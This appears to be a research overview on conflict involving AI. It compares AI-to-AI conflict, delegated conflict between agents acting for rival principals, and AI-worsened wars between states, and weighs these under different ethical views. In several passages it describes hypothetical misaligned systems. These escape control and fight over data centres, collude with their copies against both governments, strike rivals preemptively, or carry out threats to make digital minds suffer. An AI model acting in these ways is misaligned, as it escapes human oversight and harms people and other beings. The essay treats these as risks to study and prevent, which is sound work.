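The table gives all three counts for four simple worlds.

| World | Owners of frontier AI | Independent principals | AI systems with goals of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many states with obedient AI | Many | Many | None |
| One state with many misaligned systems | One | One | Many |
| Two rival states running the same model | Two | Two | None, one or two |
| One developer with many copies of one system | One | One or many | None, one or many |

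If many states have obedient AI, they can fight terrible wars with it, and their AI agents can also start wars by mistake that none of the states wanted. AI-to-AI conflict in the strict sense could not happen in this case, because the systems have no goals of their own to fight for. Diplomats, arms controllers and designers of negotiating agents would be useful, but research on what makes a misaligned system spiteful would not.

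By contrast, a single state with many misaligned systems has no rival in AI, so nobody can start a war to overtake it, though its neighbours might still fight it with older weapons. Although most people would call this world unipolar, it is the most likely of the four to produce AI-to-AI conflict, because several systems with different goals would be competing for one country's computers and electricity.

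Two rival states could run the same model if one stole it from the other. In RAND's 2025 collection on the AGI race, the policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that leading companies are far from ready to stop a capable state from doing this. Each state would then know much about what the other's AI can do, which would remove one source of disagreement about who would win a war. They could still disagree about how many chips each has, and their original dispute would remain.

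If two states used the same model, their agents could still fight each other, as Payne's game between two copies of Gemini showed. But if the model were misaligned and its copies had the same goal, they would have a reason to work together against both governments, even while the states were at war.

When one developer's system runs as many copies, whether they come into conflict depends on whom they serve. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no rival principals, and they cooperated. If the same developer rented copies to two hostile firms, the copies could fail to reach a settlement, just as agents from different developers could. Copies that keep learning from separate experience might also develop different goals.

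### How closely do rivals follow one another?

Published views on the current race mostly concern the owners of AI systems. Brundage wrote in September 2025 that a handful of American companies led the field, but that other states would not be far behind, mainly because they could steal the American systems. They would be limited mainly by the computing power needed to adapt and run what they stole. *Demonstrating Restraint*, from February 2026, says there is some chance that the United States will get powerful AI well before anyone else, since it has several advantages and a small lead might compound into a large one. Rendall and colleagues put both China and the United States at the forefront, and cite the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. These are all informed judgements, and none of them measures the gap in months.

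There is some indirect evidence for firms. In his essay for RAND, Brundage notes that outside testers now get a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months. He attributes only part of this change to closer competition, because companies have also become better at testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do, which suggests that they expect competitors to be close.

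None of this evidence measures the number of principals or the number of AI systems with goals of their own. If the US government took over the country's leading AI companies tomorrow, the number of American principals would fall from several to one, but China would face much the same American AI as before. A ranking of ten models from six companies doesn't show whether any of them has goals that its principal doesn't share. A funder therefore can't infer from a close race between companies that conflict between AI systems is likely.

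### Is a single dominant power safer?

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda says that a unipolar outcome seems, at first sight, better for avoiding failures of cooperation, because the more likely one actor is to dominate, the less likely conflict becomes, "at least after that actor has achieved dominance". It adds that the matter may not be so simple, since scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distribution of power is safest.

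Kenneth Waltz argued in 1964 that a system with two great powers is more stable than one with several, partly because each power knows whom to watch. In the same year, Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued that having more powers increases stability, because each can give less attention to a quarrel with any one of the others. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder later described how alliances among several powers can fail. A reckless ally may drag the rest into war, as in 1914, or each power may leave an aggressor for others to stop, as in the 1930s.

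These arguments are about states, and not all of them apply to AI systems. Deutsch and Singer's argument depends on attention being scarce. A government has only so many senior officials, but an AI system that can run more copies of itself could assign one to every rival. Alliances might also work differently among systems that can inspect one another's code. European history is therefore better evidence about whether several AI-armed states would fight than about whether several misaligned AI systems would.

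The word "actor" in the Center's claim could mean a state or an AI system. If one state dominates, war between great powers becomes less likely, but that state's AI systems may still fight one another if they are misaligned. A dominant AI system would have no equal left to fight, though people may be worse off. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state with superintelligent AI might replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy, only for the AI to escape and take the top place.

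*The polarity problem* compares what one superintelligent system would mean for humanity with what several would mean. If there is only one, the outcome depends entirely on whether it is aligned. If there are several, people may survive even when most are misaligned, as long as a critical mass is aligned. People might also keep some influence as a junior partner in a coalition, as small states sometimes do. But several systems could also fight a long, indecisive war, with humanity as a "civilian casualty".

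An invented example shows how much the critical mass matters. Suppose each system has a 30 per cent chance of being aligned, independently of the others. With a single system, humanity then has a 30 per cent chance of being protected. With five systems, the chance that at least two are aligned is about 47 per cent, but the chance that at least three are aligned is about 16 per cent. So five systems are better than one if two aligned systems can protect everybody, and worse if it takes three. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because developers use similar methods and may make the same mistake.

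Developers could reduce the number of AI systems without letting any one principal dominate. Torges suggests they could build either separate systems designed to be compatible or one joint system. He thinks the joint system is better on altruistic grounds, but sees at least weak reasons why developers would prefer to keep their own. Two governments that shared one system would still have to agree on what it should do, so they would bargain before building it.

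### The danger on the way to dominance

Trying to create a unipolar world might lead to conflict, even if that world would be peaceful. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. A state would race only if it believed that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But if both beliefs are true, its rivals have strong reason to stop it, by war if necessary.

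Researchers disagree about whether the winner would get a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get what it wants by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts the chance above 50 per cent if one country alone develops superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* expresses much more doubt, because the leader would have to be confident that no retaliation could do it unacceptable harm, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once.

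The danger during the race to AGI depends more on what rivals expect. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the risks of an all-out race come from the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. This would make an attack less tempting without requiring the United States to slow its own progress.

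All of this concerns a human conflict. The approach to dominance may be dangerous among misaligned AI systems for the same basic reason, because a system about to be overtaken has little to lose by fighting. But making data centres more resilient would not reduce that system's incentive to fight, and it might even make its rival harder to stop.

### When does a shift in power cause war?

As the first section described, a side that expects to grow weaker may fight now because its rival cannot promise to remain moderate later. A two-year example shows how large the shift in power has to be to cause such a war. Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 100 this year and another worth 100 next year, and a war this year would settle both. The declining side would win a war with probability 0.7 this year but 0.2 next year. Fighting in either year would reduce its payoff by 10.

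War now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to the declining side. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize of 100 this year. Next year the rising side can dictate terms, and it need only offer what the declining side could get by fighting then, 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Peace is therefore worth at most 110, so the declining side will attack even if the rising side offers it the whole prize this year.

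If the declining side's odds fall only to 0.5, it can secure 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 next year. Peace can then be worth up to 100 + 40 = 140 to that side, so a settlement is possible, but only if the rising side hands over at least 90 of this year's 100. The two sides can settle as long as the odds don't fall below 0.4.

War in the first case is still wasteful. If the rising side also loses 10 by fighting, it expects only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 from war. It would rather give the declining side all of this year's prize and 35 next year, and keep 65 for itself, but nobody can make it keep that bargain. A guarantee that the declining side would get at least 30 next year would prevent the war, even though the odds still fell to 0.2.

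*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* identifies the same problem. Other countries could accept a rival's superintelligence, and might benefit greatly from it, if the rival could guarantee not to use it against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* explains why such guarantees are hard to give. A promise backed by a large sum of money may mean nothing once AI has made that sum seem trivial. A leader's good intentions today are also weak evidence of how the country will act later, because leaders are replaced and power may change the ones who stay.

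In this example, only a change in relative power gives a state reason to attack, so fast progress that both sides share need not cause war. If both states' forces become ten times as effective over the year and the odds stay at 0.7, peace can be worth up to 160 to the side that would otherwise have attacked.

A sudden change in the odds is more dangerous than a gradual one of the same size. Suppose the prize is 100 a year for six years, and the declining side's odds fall from 0.7 to 0.45. A war now is worth 0.7 × 600 − 10 = 410 to that side. If its odds fall all at once after the first year, peace is worth at most 100 + (0.45 × 500 − 10) = 315, so it attacks. If they fall by 0.05 a year, peace is worth up to 415 in the first year, and a settlement is possible in each later year too. The declining side ends up just as weak, but its rival can compensate it each year as its odds fall.

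### Which side is likelier to attack?

A side that is evenly matched today has less reason to fight than one that is ahead. In the two-year example, a war at even odds is worth 0.5 × 200 − 10 = 90. Peace can be worth 100 even if that side expects nothing at all next year. (If the war settled ten years instead of two, the evenly matched side might well attack, because it would have much more to lose by waiting.)

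Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios in which a state starts a preventive war over AGI to stop an unfavourable change in power. They judge such a war unlikely, but they think a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A state with a monopoly is strong now and has a lot to lose when others catch up.

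A short-lived lead has mixed effects. *Demonstrating Restraint* observes that rivals who expect an American advantage to be temporary would need less reassurance, since American promises would only have to hold until they caught up. But if the United States shared that expectation, it would have more reason to use its advantage while it lasted.

The model does not explain every war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that in Fearon's and Powell's accounts, rising states should always want peace because waiting strengthens their position. Yet weak and rising states have sometimes gone to war, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. A country that is catching up in AI could also start a war, for instance if it feared that the leading country was about to cut off its supply of chips.

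### Would fast AI progress shift power between states?

AI progress could become much faster if AI systems take over improving AI. Better systems would build still better ones, in a feedback loop called an *intelligence explosion*. Rendall and colleagues describe how the loop could run through software, chip design and chip manufacturing. They quote the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if nobody agrees to slow down. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half gave at least an even chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

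Such speed could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose China is three months behind the United States and AI capability doubles every year. The American systems are then about 19 per cent more capable than China's. If capability starts doubling every month and the lead stays at three months, they become eight times as capable. Shared progress prevents war only if it leaves relative power about the same.

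However, an eightfold gap in AI capability would not produce an eightfold gap in military power. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. In his 2025 essay for RAND, Fearon argues that AGI will not make it safe to attack a nuclear power that has prepared properly. Nobody could test a disarming strike in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver them. If he is right, a state that fell far behind in AI would still have a strong bargaining position, so its odds in the example would stay above 0.2. He worries more that AGI will help small groups build weapons of mass destruction, which would increase the number of dangerous human actors without adding any great powers.

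An intelligence explosion could also make the future worth more, which could make war either less or more likely. Rendall and colleagues suggest that growth might promote peace, perhaps by largely removing scarcity as a source of conflict. But suppose that next year's prize in the two-year example grows from 100 to 1,000. War now is worth 0.7 × 1,100 − 10 = 760, and peace can match that only if the declining side's chance of winning stays at 0.67 or above, so a fall of just over three percentage points is enough for war. For growth to promote peace, states would have to care much less about their tenth hundred than about their first. That is plausible for food or consumer goods, but much less so for security, where a state mostly cares how it compares with its rivals.

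### Do leaders have to believe in it?

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers expect of AI, regardless of what it can actually do. Drawing on *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, Clark (2025) argues in *Import AI 430* that this creates an awkward choice for government advisers. If they explain how powerful AI may become, leaders may see more reason to attack a rival's project, but if they keep quiet, leaders will face the technology unprepared.

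Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders are close to starting a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and most policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like a harmless activity in a data centre. But they think a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban Missile Crisis, if it could see that its rival's AI was already undergoing an intelligence explosion.

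They also note that the complacency that makes preventive war less likely could lead states to underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control. A government that takes superintelligence seriously may be quicker to attack a rival, but also more careful about releasing misaligned systems that could later fight one another. The same belief can therefore make human conflict more likely and conflict between AI systems less likely.

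### Is faster or slower progress safer?

The sharpest disagreement about speed is between two contributors to RAND's collection. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states are unsure of one another's abilities and intentions, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the Americans and the Soviets went from crisis to crisis under deep uncertainty. Once AGI arrives, she thinks it could help leaders by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

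Brundage sees the speed itself as the danger. Companies and countries afraid of losing cut corners on safety and security, and the consequences get worse as the systems get more capable. He also thinks the pace and complexity of change would make international crises likely.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so slow progress would mean decades of uncertainty. Brundage predicts that, by the end of 2027, AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, unless somebody makes a serious effort to prevent it. On his timeline, slowing down might mean adding a year or two for safety work.

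Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as on speed. She assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, and she admits that a state that reveals these things may lose out to one that doesn't. The editors of the collection ask whether competitive pressure would make such openness less likely. If so, a fast race might bring both the uncertainty she fears and the carelessness Brundage fears. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that openness has its own risk, because a country that learns how far ahead its rival is may become more alarmed.

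Kreps's argument is almost entirely about human wars, since a simulation that helps presidents understand each other would not help two misaligned AI systems. Brundage's argument applies to both kinds of conflict because a race contributes to both, so a funder who accepts it has two reasons to support slower development. A funder who accepts Kreps's argument would have to weigh a lower risk of human war against less time to prevent conflict between AI systems.

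### What speed changes for AI systems

The reasoning behind preventive war applies to AI systems too, as in the earlier example of a system that attacks before its rival can finish a stronger successor. If both were about to gain equally strong successors, neither would have a new reason to attack.

The main difference is that the balance of power could change faster between AI systems than between states. A state needs years to build a fleet, but an AI system that gains access to a second data centre could double the number of its copies in a day. However, AI systems might be able to guarantee that they will keep a bargain, which states cannot do, by handing control to a successor built to keep it.

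Building such a successor takes time. Suppose two systems need six weeks to design one that both can check. They can finish long before the balance between them shifts if it does so once a year, but if it shifts every two weeks, the weaker system may have to choose between attacking and surrendering before the work is half done. Fast progress would also leave less time for reflection in the commitment races described earlier, which is a reason to develop the methods before a rapid takeoff begins, as researchers working on safe Pareto improvements are trying to do.

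Human supervision needs time as well. Suppose developers take two weeks to test a system for spite and retrain it. They can do this about six times per release if they release a new system every three months, but only once if competition forces them to release one every two weeks. In delegated conflict, speed also affects whether an agent can ask its principal before it acts.

Rapid progress may also make people less willing to wait. Rendall and colleagues argue that humans could stop a determined AI system only before it became superintelligent. Humans would then fear being overtaken, the AI would expect them to shut it down, and each would have a reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. That war would be between humans and AI, but AI systems could also end up fighting each other if some of them sided with people.

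A very fast takeoff might prevent conflict between AI systems by leaving one system far stronger than the rest. If capability doubled every month, a system with a three-month lead might become too strong to challenge before its competitors could react. What happened to people would then depend entirely on whether that system was aligned. If progress were slower, several systems of similar strength might coexist for years. They would have more chances to fight, but they and their developers would also have more time to find ways to settle disputes.

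It is hard to say which effect is larger. A takeoff fast enough for one system to win, but slow enough for the others to foresee that win, could be the worst case for AI-to-AI conflict. The others would know they were about to lose their bargaining power while still being strong enough to do a great deal of damage.

For states, the equivalent case is an intelligence explosion that a rival can observe but not match. Deterrence by sabotage would be hardest to maintain then, because the rival would have to act at once or lose the chance. But a state with a secure nuclear force would still be dangerous to attack if it fell behind in AI, while an escaped AI system may have no comparable deterrent.

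The table shows how changes in the number of rivals and the speed of progress affect each kind of conflict, if everything else stays the same.

| Change | AI-to-AI conflict | Delegated conflict | AI-exacerbated human conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| More owners of frontier AI | Little direct effect, but more chances for somebody to lose control of a system | More likely if the owners have different aims | Unclear: more rivals to fear, but perhaps smaller gaps between them |
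| More independent principals | Little direct effect | More likely: more agents act for people at odds | More likely: more possible disputes |
| More AI systems with goals of their own | More likely if their goals conflict | Little direct effect | Little direct effect, unless one state blames another for the damage |
| One state becomes dominant | Little effect if that state has several misaligned systems | Less likely between states afterwards | More likely on the way, less likely afterwards |
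| One AI system becomes dominant | More likely on the way if others see it coming, less likely afterwards | Depends on whom the system serves | Depends on whom the system serves |
| Fast progress that leaves relative power unchanged | More likely: less time for supervision and for building means of commitment | More likely: less time to consult principals | Little effect through shifts in power, but more risk of rushed decisions |
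| Fast progress by one side | More likely, unless that side wins before the others can react | More likely if agents can attack without asking | More likely, unless the weaker side keeps a secure nuclear force |
| Slow progress | Unclear: rivals coexist for longer but have more time to find ways of settling | Less likely: principals can correct their agents | Unclear: smaller shifts in power, but a longer period of uncertainty |

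## On which kind do ethical assumptions bear?

The number of rivals and the speed of AI progress affect how likely a conflict is, but how bad it would be depends partly on ethical assumptions. Two funders could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether a nuclear war or a fight between AI systems would be worse. They might give different weight to suffering or the far future, disagree about whether AI systems can be harmed, or be thinking of harm to different people.

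### Special weight on suffering

*Suffering-focused ethics* is a family of moral views that give special weight to preventing suffering. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes several. Under some, an act that adds to suffering is acceptable only if it also produces much more good. Some forms of negative utilitarianism hold that no amount of good can make up for the worst suffering. According to a related view, the Asymmetry, creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating a happy life is at best neutral. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry would see a war that killed everyone as terrible for the people who died, but would not count the happy descendants they might have had as a further loss.

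Giving suffering extra weight can change which of two outcomes counts as worse. Suppose a war does 10 units of harm through suffering and 90 through other losses, such as the good years that the dead would have had, while a carried-out threat does 40 units through suffering and 10 in other ways. If all units count the same, the war is twice as bad, at 100 against 50. If suffering counts ten times as much, the threat is more than twice as bad, at 410 against 190. A clash between two AI systems that felt nothing and hurt nobody else would score zero for suffering at any weight. The effect of the weight therefore depends on how much suffering an outcome involves, regardless of whether a person or an AI system caused it.

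People with suffering-focused views often concentrate on s-risks, which researchers define in different ways. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, uses the term for futures with vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far. By that standard, a thousand settled planets, each much like today's Earth, could qualify, although many people would call that future a success. The Center on Long-Term Risk instead compares the suffering with the amount we should expect in the future, counting only suffering that people could affect.

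### From a threat to vast suffering

An AI system indifferent to people might kill them for the resources they use, but it would have no obvious reason to keep them alive and in pain. It also seems unlikely that a system would want people to suffer for its own satisfaction. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this reasoning to explain why the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda concentrates on conflict. He considered threats the most plausible cause of the largest s-risks, because they give an indifferent system a reason to cause suffering.

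Suppose system A runs the computers on which a billion digital minds live. A doesn't care about these minds, but system B cares about them a great deal. A threatens to make them suffer for a thousand years unless B hands over its power stations. B has committed to never giving in to threats, because giving in would invite more of them. A has committed to carrying out every threat it makes, because otherwise nobody would believe its threats. Neither learns of the other's commitment in time, so B refuses and A carries out the threat.

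Carrying out the threat leaves both systems worse off. A uses computing power on something that doesn't serve its goals, and B gets the outcome it was trying hardest to avoid. The Effective Altruism Foundation, under whose name the 2020 agenda also appeared, therefore describes carrying out a threat as inefficient as well as harmful to its target. The digital minds lose far more than either system, though they had no part in the bargaining.

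A need not be an AI system in this story. A dictator who owned the computers could make the same threat, and B could be a foreign government. The agenda's wording covers AI-assisted humans as well as AI agents, and Torges also includes joint systems of humans and AI in his account of catastrophic bargaining failure.

The argument doesn't fit a fight between two misaligned systems well. A threat to make people suffer only works on someone who cares about them, and neither system in the first section's dispute over a data centre would have given up any chips to spare a human. The most likely target is therefore a person, or an AI system that has learned to care about what people care about, so successful alignment creates one of the conditions for such a threat to work.

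There are exceptions. A misaligned system might care about minds it created, which a rival could then threaten. A spiteful system might cause suffering without any bargaining purpose, but a system that learned spite in competition could instead satisfy it by wrecking its rival's hardware. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees an important open question in how AI systems could come to prefer the kinds of harm that destroy welfare on a vast scale.

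The argument singles out AI-to-AI conflict only if we add premises about power and behaviour. One such premise is that AI systems will be making the decisions by the time anyone can cause suffering on a cosmic scale. This is plausible if such power requires space settlement or enormous computing resources and people have lost control by then, but much less plausible if alignment succeeds and human rulers keep the final say.

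Another possible premise is that AI systems will make more threats than people do, or carry out more of them. Kokotajlo's argument that AI systems could commit themselves more firmly than people gives this some support. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which studies how to prevent s-risks, points out that societies already deal with such threats by enforcing laws, including bans on extortion. Courts may be unable to enforce these laws against an escaped AI system, as is already the case with a dictator who has an army.

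Someone who expects people to stay in charge would worry more about cruel or vengeful rulers. DiGiovanni lists malevolent agents who gain control of powerful technology as one possible cause of deliberate s-risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering suggests that measures against human malevolence might also apply to AI systems if they show similar tendencies.

Conflict is only one route to an s-risk. A reader objected to Shah that a civilisation spread across galaxies could cause more suffering than Earth now contains by using 0.01 per cent of its resources on, for instance, detailed simulations of nature. Shah agreed that he should have limited his claim to the biggest s-risks, in which somebody deliberately causes widespread suffering. DiGiovanni's classification covers both cases, because it separates deliberate harm from the side effects of large projects and from suffering that nobody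 causes, such as that of wild animals.

### Does the research matter on other views?

Shah thought the agenda made sense for people who believe that s-risks far outweigh the risk of extinction. For those who think s-risks are worse but do not far outweigh other risks, he expected other technical safety research to do more good. He thought an AI system that doesn't care about people was a more likely danger than one that carries out threats, and easier to address by technical means.

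One reader replied to Shah that parts of the agenda matter on many moral views. Much safety research relies on people to train and supervise AI systems, so it is useful to know when those people would come to believe an AI system's promises, whatever one's view of suffering. Shah still considered those parts less valuable than other options, but he narrowed his claim to technical research and added that the agenda could be quite important for strategy.

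Their disagreement is largely about facts. Shah's conclusion depends on how likely an indifferent AI system is and how well technical work can deal with it. Someone with the same values who thought that such work was nearly hopeless, or that catastrophic threats were nearly certain, could reach the opposite conclusion.

In its 2021 overview, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives reasons to prevent conflict that would hold even for someone who didn't care about suffering. A conflict could destroy humanity's prospects directly, make other disasters more likely, or waste so many resources that civilisation falls far short of what it might have achieved. The Center still considers the work more clearly important on views that aim mainly to avoid bad outcomes. All three reasons also apply to a war between states.

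### Human war and the far future

People can oppose a great-power war without a theory about the far future. The Second World War killed 66 million people. A utilitarian objects to the deaths and suffering, someone who believes in rights objects to the killing of civilians, and someone with no interest in strangers may still fear for their own family.

Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do, agree that war is bad but are mainly concerned with preventing the few wars that might permanently change the course of history. Most wars are tiny compared with the worst. 80,000 Hours reports that in a data set of 95 wars since 1816, the median war caused 8,000 battle deaths, while the average was 334,000.

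By the same profile's guess, a war killing 800 million people is about three times as likely as one killing all eight billion. If we count only the people who die, the larger war contributes more than three times as much expected harm, because 8 billion is more than three times 2.4 billion (3 × 800 million). Suppose humanity would recover from the smaller war, but the larger one would also prevent 800 billion future lives. If those lives count equally, the larger war contributes more than 300 times as much expected harm.

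Estimates of the chance of extinction through war differ widely. A model that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to past wars implies that any given war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. At that rate, fifty wars in a century would carry a 1.5 per cent chance of extinction. 80,000 Hours considers this too high, because such a war would be more than 100 times larger than the Second World War and leaders would have strong reasons to stop it. Its own rough estimate is 0.025 per cent, made up of 0.005 per cent each for nuclear, biological, conventional, AI and future weapons.

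The profile estimates a 0.025 to 1 per cent chance that war causes extinction this century. It then roughly doubles that range to allow for wars that would damage the long-term future without killing everyone, which gives the 0.05 to 2 per cent cited earlier for war as a direct cause of existential catastrophe.

Rivalry can also raise other risks without any fighting. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades, and accidental releases killed dozens of people. Similar tension over AI could lead governments to neglect safety. 80,000 Hours notes that easing the tension would reduce several dangers at once, but guesses that reducing the chance of war is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. A longtermist might therefore worry about war mostly because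 it could cause other catastrophes, and choose to work on pathogens.

A war's longest-lasting effects may come from who wins it. The Allied victory in 1945 weakened fascism and helped democracy spread. An authoritarian victor in a future war might use digital surveillance to keep power indefinitely. Because these effects could be good or bad, 80,000 Hours leaves them out of its main case for preventing a war.

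Suffering-focused longtermists have another reservation about preventing extinction. Ajantaival compares it to buying more tickets in a lottery in which some of the prizes are s-risks, whereas reducing s-risks improves the tickets humanity already holds. On this view, preventing a war that would have killed everyone spares people enormous pain, but it also keeps open futures that could contain far more. This is not an argument for letting wars happen, because Ajantaival lists escalating conflict and vengefulness among powerful agents as factors that make s-risks more likely, and most wars would leave many survivors among whom both could continue.

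The case for preventing AI-to-AI conflict depends even more on the far future. Two escaped systems fighting over a data centre next year might do less damage than a hurricane, and someone who cares only about the next few decades could leave the problem to computer security specialists. Such conflict could do enormous harm if AI systems one day control most of the world's resources, or much more than that.

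Critics reply that nobody can predict the effects of present actions so far ahead. DiGiovanni answers that people may only need to influence which lasting situation the world enters, if they can foresee that in the near term. An AI system that defeated its rivals and fixed its own goals in place could create such a situation, and so could a dictatorship that won a world war. DiGiovanni's answer therefore supports work on both kinds of conflict wherever the result would be hard to reverse.

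### If AI systems can be harmed

When two AI systems destroy the data centre they were fighting over, people lose chips and electricity. Whether the systems themselves are also harmed depends on what kind of systems they are. DiGiovanni notes that, according to some theories of consciousness, digital minds might be able to suffer, depending on how they work, but that philosophers disagree about this. An AI system might also have interests that count morally even if it feels nothing.

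How much a fight harms AI systems depends on whether only suffering counts morally or interests count too. Suppose a fight instantly and painlessly deletes a million copies of a system. If only suffering counts, the deletion does the copies no harm. If interests count and each copy wanted to go on existing, there may have been a million losses. But if the copies wanted only to have a theorem proved, and a surviving copy proves it, perhaps none of them lost anything.

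Large numbers can make a small probability important. If there is a 1 per cent chance that AI systems can suffer, a conflict that would hurt ten billion copies of a system has an expected 100 million victims. This assumes that each copy is a separate mind and can suffer as much as a person, and both assumptions are at least as uncertain as the 1 per cent estimate.

If AI systems have moral status, every kind of conflict in which they could be casualties matters more, including a human war fought with automated forces. This assumption makes the most difference to conflict between AI systems, which might otherwise have no victims once people were gone or out of reach. The argument from threats also depends on it, because if digital minds cannot suffer, anyone who wants to threaten suffering on a vast scale needs a vast number of living creatures to hold hostage.

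If simulated beings can suffer, one remedy for conflict could also cause harm. Rivals who simulate a war instead of fighting it spare their own forces, but a sufficiently detailed simulation might contain soldiers who suffer. DiGiovanni counts detailed simulations of evolution among the possible causes of s-risks. A lottery weighted by each side's agreed chance of winning the war would settle the dispute without this danger.

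### Costly to whom?

Suppose two escaped AI systems fight over a power grid and each loses half its machines. Both would have preferred a settlement, so the fight is bad by their own standards. It also harms people who lose their electricity. But people who hope to regain control of the systems may welcome a fight that weakens both, and would have more to fear from an alliance. If both systems were spiteful enough, they might also be content with the result.

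Clifton and colleagues ask instead whether the systems' human principals would approve of a conflict on reflection. This standard works well for the two governments whose satellite-defence systems start a war by mistake. It is less helpful for escaped systems, because their former owners would probably reject anything the systems did, including making peace with each other. A war that a ruler would endorse after long thought also meets the standard, even though the people being bombed would reject it. The standard is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a conflict does.

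In a conflict between AI systems, it may be unclear whether the parties have a point of view that deserves any weight. Human wars raise this difficulty less often, because the people who are harmed can usually say so and almost everyone accepts that their judgement counts.

Threats are hard to judge for a similar reason. If B gives in to A's threat against the digital minds, nobody suffers and the outcome counts as a peaceful settlement in the bargaining model, but B would consider it robbery. A threat can also do good, as when the prospect of prison deters a thief. Whether a successful threat counts as a harm depends on whose aims it serves, for governments and AI systems alike.

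### Three outcomes on three views

The table ranks three invented outcomes by how bad they would be. In the first, a war kills a billion people. In the second, AI systems no longer under human control fight each other and destroy most of the world's computers. In the third, someone carries out a threat and makes a trillion beings, none alive today, suffer for centuries.

| Ethical view | Worst | Next | Least bad | Empirical premises the ranking needs |
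|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | War | Clash of AI systems | Executed threat | The clash does less harm to people than the war |
| Everyone's happiness and suffering count equally, whenever they live | War | Executed threat | Clash of AI systems | Civilisation never recovers from the war and would otherwise have had a vast and mostly happy future; the clash destroys little of value |
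| Preventing suffering comes first, whenever it occurs | Executed threat | War | Clash of AI systems | None for putting the threat first; for putting the war above the clash, that the clash causes less suffering to people and AI systems |

The ranking depends most on facts under the view that counts happiness and suffering equally. If civilisation recovered from the war within a few centuries, the executed threat would probably move to the top. If the AI systems were going to use their computers to support trillions of happy minds, the clash might also move up.

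DiGiovanni accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. A funder who puts suffering first might therefore still worry more about the war, if they thought a threat on such a scale had almost no chance of being made and carried out. But none of the rankings would change if the threat came from a dictator instead of an AI system, because all three views judge it by what happens to the victims.
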